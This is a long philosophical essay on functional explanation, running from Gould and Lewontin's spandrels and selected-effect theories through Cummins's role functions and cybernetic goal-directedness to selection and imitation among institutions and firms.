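In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues were too quick to explain traits by natural selection. Their paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, starts with St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. They argued that anyone who puts a dome on such arches gets these spaces, whether or not he wants them, and that the artists at St Mark's made good use of them. Each spandrel beneath the main dome holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man pouring water from a pitcher below him. The picture fits so well that a visitor might think the builders had made the space to hold it.

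They thought that biologists often made the visitor's mistake. Biologists would divide an animal into separate traits and propose a use for each. If one proposed use turned out to be wrong, they would propose another, and hardly ever consider that the trait might be a side effect of how the animal grows. For example, blood is red because of the chemistry of the molecule that carries oxygen in it, so the colour need not have a use of its own.

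A side effect can be useful in the way that an adaptation would be. Godfrey-Smith takes an example from the biologist Richard Levins. Many invertebrates develop faster in the heat and end up smaller as adults, apparently because of basic facts about their metabolism. For fruit flies, size matters most in dry conditions, where a larger body loses water less easily. In parts of the Middle East, the hot places are humid and the cool places are dry, so the flies grow large where they need to. Around Puerto Rico, the warm places are the dry ones, so the flies there stay small where it harms them most. A biologist who studied only the Middle Eastern flies might conclude that this growth pattern was an adaptation to dry air. Godfrey-Smith denies that it has this function, because the flies would grow that way whether it helped them or not.

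Chance can also make a trait common. If a storm carries five snails to an island and four of them happen to have dark shells, most snails there may have dark shells for a long time, even if the colour makes no difference to them. Biologists call such random changes in frequency drift. They are largest in small populations, and they can also stop a useful variant from spreading. The philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a moth whose wing pattern gives it some camouflage, though less than other patterns would. Those better patterns have kept appearing in places with unusually many hungry birds, so they have never replaced the existing one. The moths benefit from their camouflage, but bad luck is a large part of the reason they have this pattern rather than a better one.

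Other traits have selected functions that changed over time. The first proto-wings were too small for flight, and McClamrock suggests that they spread because they helped animals regulate their temperature. Later they helped animals move on the ground and eventually in the air, and from then on selection for flight shaped the wings' muscles and size. Flight therefore explains much about present-day wings, but not why there were proto-wings in the first place. Durkheim's paternity rule, whose use changed between Rome and modern France, follows the same pattern if its new use helped keep it in force.

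A vestige is the remnant of a trait that has lost its use. Some fish that live in dark caves start to grow eyes as embryos, but the eyes then waste away. Selection for sight explains why their ancestors had eyes, but it no longer maintains eyes in the cave fish. Godfrey-Smith handles such cases by defining a trait's function as the effect for which selection has recently kept it in the population. On this definition, seeing is no longer a function of the cave fish's eyes.

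This raises the question of how recent the selection must be. Cummins observed that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, we would still say that their wings were for flying. McClamrock agrees, and explains this by all the help that flying gave them in the past. On Godfrey-Smith's approach, the wings would keep that function for a while but eventually lose it. There is probably no exact date when this happens, either for wings or for an old custom that people keep up after its benefits have gone.

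Defenders of adaptationist reasoning, the practice of looking first for an explanation by selection, answered Gould and Lewontin in several ways. Ernst Mayr wrote in 1983 that asking what an organ is for had produced most of the progress in physiology for centuries. He also thought that biologists should try explanations by selection before settling for chance, because nobody can directly prove that chance was responsible. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett reconsidered Gould and Lewontin's example of St Mark's. He argued that builders knew several ways to fill the corners under a dome, and that those of St Mark's chose smooth curved triangles because these were good surfaces for mosaics.

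Dennett may well be right about Venice, but it hardly matters for biology, since blood would still be red without having been selected for its colour. Mayr's argument is a good reason to look for a use first, but not to accept the first plausible one. If a short search finds no use, that is only weak evidence that the trait arose by chance.

The best answer to Gould and Lewontin's complaint is to test a trait's proposed uses against each other. People have suggested that a zebra's stripes confuse lions, cool the animal or help it recognise its companions. In 2014 Tim Caro and colleagues compared the striped and unstriped members of the horse family, and found that the striped ones tend to live where biting flies are active for much of the year. None of the other explanations fitted nearly as well. Comparisons like this answer much of the complaint, because the data could have turned out otherwise.

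### Lasting without copying

Millikan's definition requires copying, and Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that this requirement is arbitrary. His main example is the synapse, a connection through which one nerve cell signals to another. In a normal kitten, most cells in one layer of the visual cortex respond to both eyes. In the early 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel covered one eye of newborn kittens. After a few months, most of these cells responded only to the open eye, and they still did not respond to the other eye after the experimenters uncovered it.

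The researchers inferred that the connections compete, and that active ones drive out inactive ones, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept cells that responded to both. If disuse alone eliminated connections, these kittens would have lost those cells. Synapses do not reproduce, but the surviving ones are there because they carried visual information and the competing ones did not. Garson concludes that carrying this information is their function. On his theory, a trait's function is whatever activity led to its "differential reproduction" or "differential retention" within a population, meaning that it was copied more, or lasted longer, than the alternatives.

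Garson defends this by appeal to consistency. Philosophers accept selected functions because they explain why a trait is there, distinguish functions from accidents and allow for malfunction, and differential retention does the same. Millikan could reach a similar result for synapses, since she allows a thing to derive a function from whatever produced it. The brain's way of eliminating synapses presumably evolved because it fits the brain to its surroundings, so the synapses it leaves would have the derived function of fitting the brain to its surroundings. Garson finds this needlessly indirect.

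Many things last longer than others, which is a difficulty for Garson. On a beach, waves wear away the soft rocks and leave the hard ones. Hardness has led to the differential retention of the hard rocks, so it seems that its function must be to resist erosion, and that a rock which crumbles has malfunctioned. Garson first replied that scattered rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the next. Neander then asked him to imagine the rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson added that each member of a population must affect many others, not just its neighbours. Peter Schulte answered with rocks that smash into each other as they roll down a mountain, and Brandon Conley with rocks in a tumbling machine.

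In 2024 Garson revised his definition again. The members of a population must now affect each other's chances through their use of a common resource. Animals at a waterhole do this when one drinks water that another needs or helps another reach the water. Rocks have no functions under this definition because they don't use up any resource.

In *Function, persistence, and selection*, Bourrat (2021) had already objected to Garson's reliance on populations. He cites Lewontin's case of two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates in more broth than they can use. Neither strain affects the other, yet biologists would call the faster strain's growing share natural selection. The 2024 definition still has trouble with this case because the bacteria do not limit each other's food. It seems to follow that whatever makes the faster strain divide faster gets no function from this history,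 which is a serious drawback of excluding rocks this way.

Bourrat accepts that resisting erosion is a function of rocks' hardness, but considers it a weak and uninteresting one. When things only persist, an improvement in one cannot spread to the others, and the collection can only shrink. Copying lets an improvement become common so that the next can build on it, and many rounds of this can produce an eye. He suggests treating function as a matter of degree, with hearts ranking far above rocks. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, instead defended Millikan's requirement of copying, arguing that supporters of the wider theory had not yet produced a workable notion of a population. The debate has since moved to ecosystems. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, accept that Garson's theory avoids some of the problems that made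 the older one a poor fit for ecology.

This dispute matters for the social sciences because only some institutions spread by copying. Guala's *Social Kinds* gives several examples of things that do. Stirrups appeared in China around the fourth century and reached Japan and Europe over the next three hundred years. The French Revolution made everyone in Paris keep to the right side of the road, and Napoleon's conquests spread the rule across the continent. But copying alone does not establish a function, because a rule of driving on the left would presumably have spread just as well if Napoleon had preferred it.

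Other institutions last without being copied. Suppose three charities in a town depend on the same donors, and two of them close. The third survives because its annual dinner brings in money that would otherwise have gone to the others. On Garson's theory, the dinner still has the function of raising money. Now suppose two monasteries stood in separate valleys. One was built of stone because there were no trees nearby, and the other was built of timber and burned down. The stone explains why the first monastery is still standing, just as hardness explains why the rocks last. But the monasteries did not compete, so the stone has no selected function on Garson's theory, though Bourrat could allow it a weak one.

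A historian can explain all of these survivals without deciding what to call them. Bourrat's point about improvement is more useful in practice. If an institution has merely outlasted others, its age is poor evidence that its parts work well together, because they did not come from a series of copied improvements. The people who run it may have improved it over time, but showing that requires separate evidence.

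### What evolution "wants"

When biologists say that evolution "wants" animals to breed, or "designed" the heart to pump, they mean that in the past, variants with a certain effect left more descendants than variants without it. This shorthand is harmless as long as it isn't taken to mean that a trait appeared because it was going to be useful, since evolution has no foresight. If some animals in a population facing a new disease are already resistant, or become so by mutation, their descendants may take over. Otherwise the population may die out, because resistance does not appear just because the animals need it.

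The function a trait was selected for is different from what the animal wants. Sexual desire presumably exists because it led to offspring, but a couple who use contraception are not mistaken about what they want. Evolution explains why they have the desire, but what they want and believe explains their behaviour. Inferring a person's hidden motive from an evolutionary function confuses these two explanations.

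A selected effect need not be good for the animal. Some salmon die from reproducing, even though their reproductive organs are working properly. A worker bee defends the hive by stinging, which often kills her. Stinging does not generally increase the number of her own offspring, but it helps her mother, the queen, who carries many of the same genes, to have more. Some stretches of DNA spread within the genome by inserting extra copies of themselves, and may do nothing for the organism. So an effect can explain a trait because it helped a gene, an organism or a family.

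A selected effect may sometimes help a whole group, although biologists disagree about how often that matters. David Sloan Wilson gives the example of water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds. Selection among individuals may favour sexually aggressive males, while selection among groups works against them, so the male behaviour that selection favours depends on which level is considered.

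Garson holds that learning can also create functions, which would complicate things further. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue things like food and sex. In an addict, learning may also give it the function of making the addict pursue cocaine at the expense of both. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg objects that a theory should not produce such conflicts. Garson replies that they are an interesting result and that the traditional theory has them too, as the water striders show. His reply seems right, provided that anyone who names a function also says which process produced it.

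Claims about what a practice does "for society" often lack the same information. A rain ceremony that survived because it gave the elders prestige may have done nothing for the group.

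## Function as a role, and systems that steer towards a goal

A surgeon repairing a heart valve needs to know what the valve does for the body, not how hearts evolved. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that scientists mostly talk about functions to answer this kind of question. Earlier philosophers, including Hempel and Ernest Nagel, had assumed that stating a thing's function explains why it is there. Cummins thought that the heart's pumping instead explains how the blood circulates.

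On his analysis, a part has the function of doing F in a larger system if it can do F there and doing F helps explain how the system does something else. His simplest example is an assembly line. We explain how the line produces a car by listing the workers' and machines' tasks and the order they do them in. A worker's function is the task that appears in this explanation. A worker may also whistle, but whistling isn't his function because it doesn't help explain how the line makes cars.

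A role function of this kind explains how something works, but not why it is there. Cummins imagined a stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. Its function is to cast a shadow that shows the time, but it is there because the building fell. If a mason had put it there to tell the time, his reason would explain its presence, as in any intentional explanation.

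### Fingerprints and the choice of a system

Police forces use fingerprints to identify people. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out that this is possible only because the police also have ways to collect, store and retrieve the prints. Fingerprints have a role function in police surveillance, but they did not evolve because the police could use them. A police chief who wants to know why identification takes so long should look at her filing system and doesn't need to know how fingerprints evolved.

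The observer chooses the system and the capacity to explain. If the system is a locked phone, the same fingerprint works as a key. The answers are not arbitrary, though. Once somebody asks how the police identify suspects, it is a fact that fingerprints contribute and the colour of the filing cabinets does not.

An analysis of roles can also fail outright if the capacity it is meant to explain does not exist. Nobody can explain how the Hopi ceremony makes rain, because it doesn't. An analysis is doubtful when nobody can find the people or objects that are supposed to play the roles, which is the problem with most conspiracy theories. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa also warn against stretching a good analysis too far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how air traffic controllers predict the positions of thousands of planes, and suggested that families and nation states do something similar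 when they worry about their future place in society. But a family that hopes to improve its social position has little that corresponds to a radar screen or a controller.

### Does everything have a function?

Many philosophers think too many effects count as functions under this analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes a lump of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt helps explain how the pipe controls the flow of water, so under this analysis it seems to have a function. The heart's thumping raises the same problem, and Cummins himself discussed a version of it. Each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, these sounds together make up a "circulatory noise", and the heart's contribution is the throbbing. The question is whether throbbing audibly is therefore one of the heart's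 functions.

Cummins answered that talk of functions is worthwhile to the extent that the parts do simpler things than the whole, and different kinds of things, so that the way they are organised explains most of what the whole can do. An assembly line meets this standard easily, because no single worker's task is anything like making a car. The circulatory noise hardly meets it, because it is only several noises added together. He admitted that the difference is one of degree. He also allowed that the heart could function as a noise-maker in an explanation of something psychological, such as how a regular beat affects the listener.

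The reply works well for the noise but less well for the dirt. Suppose a heating engineer finds that the upstairs radiators stay warm only because dirt in one pipe stops the water from running back. That is a proper explanation of a fairly complicated system, and she may well say that the dirt is working as a valve. She would be right, and the description is harmless because she has not said that the dirt is there in order to work as a valve.

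Social scientists go wrong when they treat something's role as the reason it exists. Unemployment may help employers to resist demands for higher pay, and it has a role function relative to that capacity. Relative to a different capacity, it could also have a role in filling public libraries on weekday mornings. Identifying these roles does not explain why there is unemployment.

### Persistence and plasticity

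Some systems keep reaching the same result even when something gets in the way. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to describe them without mentioning minds. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of wartime research on aiming anti-aircraft guns at where a plane would be when the shell arrived. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, even though the clock serves its owner's purpose, because its hands are not heading for any particular position. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour is purposeful because signals from the target change its course.

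They called this control by error "negative feedback". If the torpedo drifts to the left of the ship, the mechanism turns it to the right. Positive feedback instead adds to whatever is already happening.

Ernest Nagel later listed two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence means the system returns to its course after a disturbance, as the torpedo does when a current pushes it aside. Plasticity means it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. Nagel's own example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. Neither mark requires anyone to want the outcome. Stafford Beer, a later writer on cybernetics, turned this idea into the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does".

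A marble in a bowl is a problem for this definition because it has both marks. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if pushed. Nagel added a further condition to exclude processes that follow directly from simple physical laws, but Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds the condition obscure and thinks that definitions based on behaviour alone have failed. Such definitions also do not easily account for goals that a system never reaches. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up, and its movements need not show where it was going.

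Okasha suggests looking inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. He is not sure that this covers every biological case, and he takes seriously the idea that people project goals onto processes that have little in common. Lee and McShea (2020) report in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that philosophers have not agreed on a definition of goal-directedness. For the social sciences, it is enough to treat persistence and plasticity as evidence of a goal-directed system and then look for the parts that produce them.

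Even when a system really has a goal, that goal can differ from the function it was selected for. Some plankton move up and down in the water each day in response to the light, so that the light around them stays fairly constant. Okasha thinks the behaviour probably evolved because it helped them avoid predators. An experimenter could use a lamp to make them swim into danger while still keeping the light around them constant.

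### What a thermostat has that a society may lack

Suppose somebody sets a thermostat to 20°C. That setting is the target. A sensor measures the temperature of the air, and the device compares the measurement with the target. When the room cools to 19°C, it switches on the furnace, which is the effector, the part that acts on the room. When the room is warm enough, it switches the furnace off. If somebody opens a window, the furnace runs for longer. (A good thermostat keeps the room so steady that statistics may show no link between the furnace and the temperature.)

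The system fails differently depending on which part fails. If the furnace breaks, the sensor registers the cold but the system cannot heat the room. If a candle burns under the sensor, the furnace stays off and the rest of the room gets cold, because the system controls only the temperature that the sensor measures. Similarly, a police chief ordered to reduce recorded crime may find it easiest to record fewer of the crimes that occur.

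Some social organisations have all three parts. Many central banks aim for inflation of about 2% a year. Statisticians measure prices, and the bank raises interest rates when inflation is too high and lowers them when it is too low. A bank that reacts to old figures risks overcorrecting, a mistake typical of such systems. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that overshoots its target, corrects too strongly and overshoots further in the other direction until it misses altogether. They compared it to patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water.

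But people wrote down the central bank's target. For a whole society to be goal-directed, say towards staying united, something in it would have to set a level of unity to return to. That level need not be written down, since nobody wrote down how much water human blood should contain. Somebody would also have to notice when unity fell, as a priest notices empty pews, and the response would have to raise it again.

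The chain that might sustain the Hopi ceremony does not steer towards a goal as it stands. If many families move to the city and the ties between them weaken, fewer people come to the next ceremony, which weakens the ties further. This is positive feedback, which can keep a thriving ceremony going but speeds the decline of a failing one. If the elders visited every family that stayed away, they would be both sensor and effector, and the ceremony might recover from quite a bad year.

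Durkheim's account of punishment is a mixed case. Punishment corrects the damage a crime would otherwise do to shared sentiments. But if those sentiments weaken for some other reason, people are less inclined to punish, and nothing in the account brings the sentiments back.

### Parts that maintain what they depend on

By pumping blood, a heart sustains the body it needs to survive. Some philosophers and biologists therefore hold that a part's function is whatever it does to maintain the organisation it depends on. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) uses this idea to distinguish organisms from devices. A thermostat gets its purpose from the people who use it, and warming the room does nothing to repair the thermostat. The parts of a cell, by contrast, help maintain the processes that replace them. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama) likewise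 bases an organism's goals on its self-maintenance rather than on past selection.

This view has some attractive results. The heart's thumping does not help keep the heart alive, so it is not a function. The heart of Millikan's accidental double would have a function from its first beat, even though it has no history.

The view also has awkward results. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, so it seems to maintain itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson object to calling everything that persists an agent, whether a flame, a hurricane or a thermostat. They ask whether a system regenerates the structures that keep it going, and a flame does not regenerate its wick. Reproduction is a harder case. Some salmon die from reproducing, so their reproductive organs can hardly have the function of maintaining the fish. A defender could say that the organs maintain the salmon's line of descent, but that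 brings back much of the history of copying that the view was meant to avoid.

This view seems to suit institutions because it requires neither copying nor competition. If a charity would close without its annual dinner, each dinner keeps the charity open to hold the next one, so the dinner helps to explain its own continuation. But a practice can depend on an organisation without doing anything for it. The same charity may pay for a newsletter that nobody reads, and the newsletter will survive just as long as the dinner.

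### Parsons and the social organism

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons applied a similar idea to society as a whole. He wrote that living systems are in some sense self-regulating, and gave the example of a warm-blooded animal, which must lose less heat, produce more, or do both when the weather turns cold. Parsons said that the word "function" should be understood in this context.

Talcott Parsons thought a social system has to meet four needs, which a McGraw Hill textbook summary lists as adaptation, goal attainment, integration and the maintenance of cultural patterns. He expected systems to tend towards equilibrium. In his account, people learn shared norms and values as they grow up, and their conformity produces social order. When strain disturbs that order, corrective mechanisms restore it. For example, if young people stopped respecting the law, parents, teachers and judges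 would respond until most young people respected it again.

Parents and judges do respond to such things. But Parsons also argued that a system which stays stable while its surroundings change must contain mechanisms that adjust it. Cummins allows some reasoning of this kind. Biologists can infer from an animal's coordinated movements that it has nerves, because they have no other good explanation. But stability has many other explanations. The marble stays at the bottom of the bowl without a regulator, and a society may stay much the same because people have habits, because change is expensive, or because the army shoots protesters.

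Comparing a society to an animal also requires a boundary. An animal has a skin, so a physiologist can tell inside from outside. It is harder to say where a society ends, since a Polish builder who works in Berlin and sends money to his parents in Kraków belongs to two societies, or perhaps to one larger one. An investigator may draw the line wherever it is useful and ask what role the builder's money plays within it, but drawing it can't give the people inside a common drive to survive.

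It is just as hard to say what would count as a society's death. An animal dies if its temperature strays too far from normal. The French Revolution abolished the monarchy and the privileges of the nobility, but most French people went on living in the same villages. If that counts as survival through adaptation, a society can survive almost anything, and the claim that its institutions meet its survival needs has little content. One might say instead that institutions keep society in good working order. Cummins found a similar suggestion by Hempel about organisms circular. Being in working order means performing one's functions properly, so we cannot use working order to identify the functions.

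Merton, himself a functionalist, objected to his colleagues' assumptions that the parts of a society fit closely together, that every part does something vital, and that nothing else could take its place. He thought researchers should investigate the degree of integration in each case. The assumptions also had political consequences, because if a society is like a body, a reformer is like an amateur surgeon, and it is safer to leave everything alone. But societies usually survive losing a part. Even bodies are not perfectly harmonious, since some stretches of DNA copy themselves without benefiting the organism.

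Dahrendorf (1958), in *Out of Utopia*, complained that sociologists had come to study society as if it never changed, like the imaginary societies of utopian writers. Parsons's scheme treats a strike as a strain and focuses on how order returns. The strikers may see it as their best chance in years, and if they win, the factory may never return to its old rules. Parsons did allow for change, since he counted an organism's growth as a kind of stability. But a kitten grows into a cat in a known sequence, and nobody has found a similar sequence for predicting what a society will become after a revolution.

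Some critics of the existing order also thought of society as an organism. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note that some Marxist theories, though by no means all, give capitalism the same built-in drive to survive. In these theories, capitalism is prone to crises and the state has to protect and repair it. Governments have rescued failing banks, but finance ministers watch for the failures and decide to lend the money, so the target, the sensor and the effector are all in the ministry. The ministers' aims and the pressures on them may explain the rescues without any drive that belongs to capitalism.

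Marx himself described a more modest process. A capitalist who ignores profit goes bankrupt, whatever his reasons. Factory owners therefore pursue profit with persistence and plasticity. They cut wages one year and buy machines the next, even if some would rather do something else. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa conclude that the owners have goals, while capitalism is the environment in which they act. An owner who pays generous wages and loses his customers to cheaper rivals closes whether or not he learns anything from it, and the remaining factories belong to people who kept their costs down.

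## What can do the work of natural selection in society

When a factory owner who pays above-average wages goes out of business, the average wage in the industry falls, although no other owner has cut wages. The mix of factories has changed, just as natural selection changes the mix of animals in a population. Selection can shape a social practice only if society has equivalents of variation, inheritance and unequal survival.

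Suppose few of a country's bakeries opened on Sundays thirty years ago, and most do now. Five processes could have produced this change without anyone planning it.

| Process | What varies | What does the selecting | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure and growth | Bakeries' opening days | Customers, whose spending determines which bakeries close or expand | The opening days of surviving bakeries and their new branches |
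| Imitation | Bakeries' opening days | Bakers looking for a successful rival to copy | The opening days they copy |
| Reinforcement | The days one baker tries | The same baker, who repeats whatever raised his takings | His routine |
| Choice of personnel | Managers' habits | The head office of a chain, which hires and promotes | The habits of the managers who stay |
| Competition between groups | Towns' customs | People deciding where to live and shop | The customs of the towns that grow |

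The industry can be transformed as some bakeries fail and others grow, even if no baker changes his habits, whereas imitation and reinforcement work by changing those habits. An explanation may also need none of the five mechanisms. If most bakers already wanted to open on Sundays and did so once parliament lifted a ban on Sunday trading, their intentions explain the change.

### Adding up and selecting

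An invisible-hand explanation, named after Adam Smith's phrase, shows how a pattern that looks planned arose from the actions of people who were not aiming at it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described two kinds in 1978, and Curren examined both in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (1987). Aggregate explanations show how the separate actions of many people add up to the pattern. In a functional-evolutionary explanation, a practice survived because it did something useful for the society that had it.

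Her fullest example of adding up is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Seventy people, half of them black and half white, live in a row of houses in random order. Nobody wants to be in a minority in their neighbourhood, which extends four houses in each direction. Anyone who is in a minority moves to the nearest place where they would not be. After two rounds of moves everyone is satisfied, and the row consists of six segregated clusters that nobody was trying to create.

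People's wishes explain these clusters, but no earlier clusters had effects that made these more likely, so they have no selected function. Ullmann-Margalit's story about banks is less clear-cut. Goldsmiths once charged a small fee to keep customers' gold safe. They noticed that customers rarely withdrew it all at once, so they could lend most of it out. The banking system that grew from this creates money, although nobody invented it to do so. The goldsmiths presumably kept lending because they earned interest, which is reinforcement. But they weren't responding to the growth of the money supply, which was at that stage a by-product.

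Curren doubted that functional-evolutionary explanations often apply to societies. Selection needs a range of variants, and he questioned whether Hopi rain dances had defeated rival practices that were worse at uniting the group. The dances may have displaced other activities only by taking up people's time and energy. People can also foresee that some arrangements would fail and never try them, which leaves fewer variants to select from.

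He also argued that selection explains nothing by itself. He held that a practice survives either because people go about their private affairs or because somebody designed it well, and that the fate of its rivals is largely irrelevant. This seems wrong, because although one bakery's accounts may explain why it is still open, explaining why nearly all the surviving bakeries open on Sundays also requires knowing that those that stayed shut that day failed more often.

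Curren's own example of a self-reinforcing pattern shows that a loop can exist without selection. Violence in the United States frightens people into buying handguns, which they hide badly. Burglars steal the guns, and criminals then use them because the police cannot trace them to their new owners. The resulting violence frightens more people. Fear helps keep this cycle going, but the cycle was not selected over alternatives, and it seems to benefit no one except gun makers.

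### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates change by selection from other change. Imagine a country with 100 newspapers. Fifty give crime 10% of their space and fifty give it 30%, so the average is 20%. Over ten years some papers close and others open on the same model as existing ones, leaving forty low-crime papers (0.8 times the original number) and sixty high-crime papers (1.2 times). The average share of space for crime is now (40 × 10% + 60 × 30%) ÷ 100, or 22%. It has risen by two points although no paper has changed the share it gives to crime.

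Price's equation gives the same result:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is a paper's share of crime news and w is the number of papers that succeed it, counting the paper itself if it survives. A bar means an average, Δ means a change, and E means the average over the original papers. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much papers with more crime news tend to have more successors. In words, the change in the average share of crime news equals the change due to unequal success plus the change between papers and their successors.

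Low-crime papers are 10 points below average for crime and 0.2 below average for successors, while high-crime papers are 10 points and 0.2 above. Multiplying the two differences gives 2 for both groups, so the covariance is 2 points. Dividing by the average number of successors, which is 1, leaves it at 2 points.

Suppose that every editor also cuts crime news by one percentage point. The last part of the equation becomes −1, and the average rises only to 21%. A researcher who interviewed the editors would hear only about cuts, and would probably be surprised that the average had risen.

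The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show what caused the unequal success. High-crime papers may have multiplied because readers like crime stories, because those papers happened to be cheaper, or by luck. The green balls in Sober's toy pose the same problem. The average could also have risen from 20% to 22% without any closures if every editor had added two percentage points. Distinguishing these histories requires a record of which papers opened, closed and changed.

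### Do markets select for efficiency?

Economists took up selection partly to defend one of their main assumptions, that firms maximise profits. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces the dispute to 1939, when Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen set prices by working out their full costs and applying a rule of thumb, rather than as the theory required.

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms cannot maximise profits, because they do not know the future. He thought economists could still make predictions about firms, because those that lose money disappear, whatever their reasoning was. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his summary: "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability."

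Alchian imagined thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, because drivers on the other roads will run out of fuel. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, although no driver has changed his route. Alchian did not think real firms act at random. In his account, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

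Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read Alchian as showing that economists may model firms as if they were rational. Milton Friedman made the "as if" argument famous in 1953. He pointed out that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each had worked out how to get the most sunlight. Similarly, he argued, businessmen may act from habit or by chance, but those whose behaviour is far from maximising profits will not stay in business for long.

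This is a stronger claim than selection can support. Alchian himself noted that the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Competition cannot favour Sunday opening if no baker has thought of it.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the fullest reply in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, firms follow routines, which are established ways of setting prices, hiring staff or deciding how much to invest. These routines correspond to genes, and firms look for new ones mainly when the old ones bring poor results. A routine can then spread by selection only if the firms that have it keep it and use their profits to grow. For example, a profitable baker who is happy with one shop does little to spread his methods.

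Selection also acts only on what firms have done. Suppose one baker charges the most profitable price by habit, and another works it out from the cost of flour. They do equally well while the cost of flour stays the same, so competition cannot favour either. When it doubles, only the second adjusts correctly. Friedman's argument gives no reason to expect that most surviving bakers will be like the second, yet economists use the assumption that firms maximise profit mainly to predict how they respond to change.

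Profit and survival can even conflict. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) modelled firms whose earnings vary by chance. A firm that maximises its owners' profits pays out its spare cash, and sooner or later a run of bad luck ruins it, whereas a firm that keeps more cash than its owners would like may last for ever. After a long time, almost all the surviving firms in the model have not maximised profits.

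Evidence from real industries is mixed on whether competition selects for efficiency. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes nearly twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. In China and India, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios of more than five to one. If competition quickly eliminated inefficient plants, these gaps should be smaller. But plants that are productive one year tend to be productive the next, so selection has lasting differences to act on.

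Most research on this subject measured productivity by revenue, which understates the efficiency of producers that charge less. Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves and sells them for £1 each, while another makes 120 from the same flour and labour and sells them for 90p. The second bakery is 20% more efficient but takes only 8% more money. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying eleven fairly uniform products, including bread, concrete and ice, for which they could observe quantities and prices separately. The correlation between a plant's price and its physical productivity was −0.54, so efficient plants tended to charge less. The correlation between price and revenue productivity was 0.16.

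They also estimated demand for each plant's product, meaning how much it sold given its price. A plant one standard deviation above average in efficiency was about one percentage point less likely to close within five years, while the same advantage in demand reduced the chance of closing by about five points. Markets therefore select for profitability, and efficiency is only one source of it. A concrete plant may outlast a more efficient one because it is closer to the building sites.

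Competition can also raise productivity without driving any firm out of business, if it frightens managers into working harder. Backus (2014) tried to separate these effects in the American ready-mixed concrete industry, where plants in more competitive markets are more productive. In the version published in 2020, he found no sign that more competitive markets weeded out weak plants more strictly or moved more business to strong ones. Instead, plants seemed to become more productive in response to competition, perhaps by specialising, investing or managing better. That is reinforcement or planning, so even a clear link between competition and efficiency is weak evidence of selection among firms.

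Selection among firms also varies over time. Ryan Decker and colleagues (2020) found that the link between an American business's productivity and its employment growth had weakened since the 1980s.

### Copying success without knowing its cause

Imitation can spread a practice much faster than bankruptcy can, because nobody has to wait for a firm to close. But imitators have to guess which of a successful firm's practices made it successful.

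Strang and Macy's *In search of excellence* (2001) presents a computer model of this kind of guesswork, in which a firm that thinks it is failing copies its most successful peers. The model produced realistic waves of adoption even when the practices were worthless. For example, twenty firms out of a hundred might hold a morning meeting that has no effect on profits. One of them has a lucky year and makes the highest profit, so struggling firms start to hold morning meetings. Many of those firms then improve, because a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one, and they credit the meeting. Others have another bad year and drop the meeting for the next fashion.

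The fads were most robust when the practices had a small benefit. Such practices ought to spread and stay in use, but luck can easily hide the benefit from a manager who has only a few years of results.

Strang and Still (2004), in *In search of the Èlite*, compared the model with reports from managers on benchmarking teams, which study how other firms do things. The model matched the reports fairly well. The managers were trying to solve problems and relied heavily on success stories. They also paid close attention to prestigious firms, so Strang and Still revised the model to let firms copy a corporate elite. *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, by Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, added consultants who copy their own best-performing competitors, in contrast to the view that consultants engineer fashions through clever rhetoric.

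The meeting's supposed effect on profits, like the amulet's power against ghosts, cannot explain its spread, however many firms adopt it. But real organisations can benefit from looking modern. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe research on organisations that adopt procedures because others regard them as proper, and then find it easier to win grants, make contracts and attract ambitious staff. If a hospital keeps a strategic plan because donors expect one, the plan has the function of satisfying donors, even if doctors never read it.

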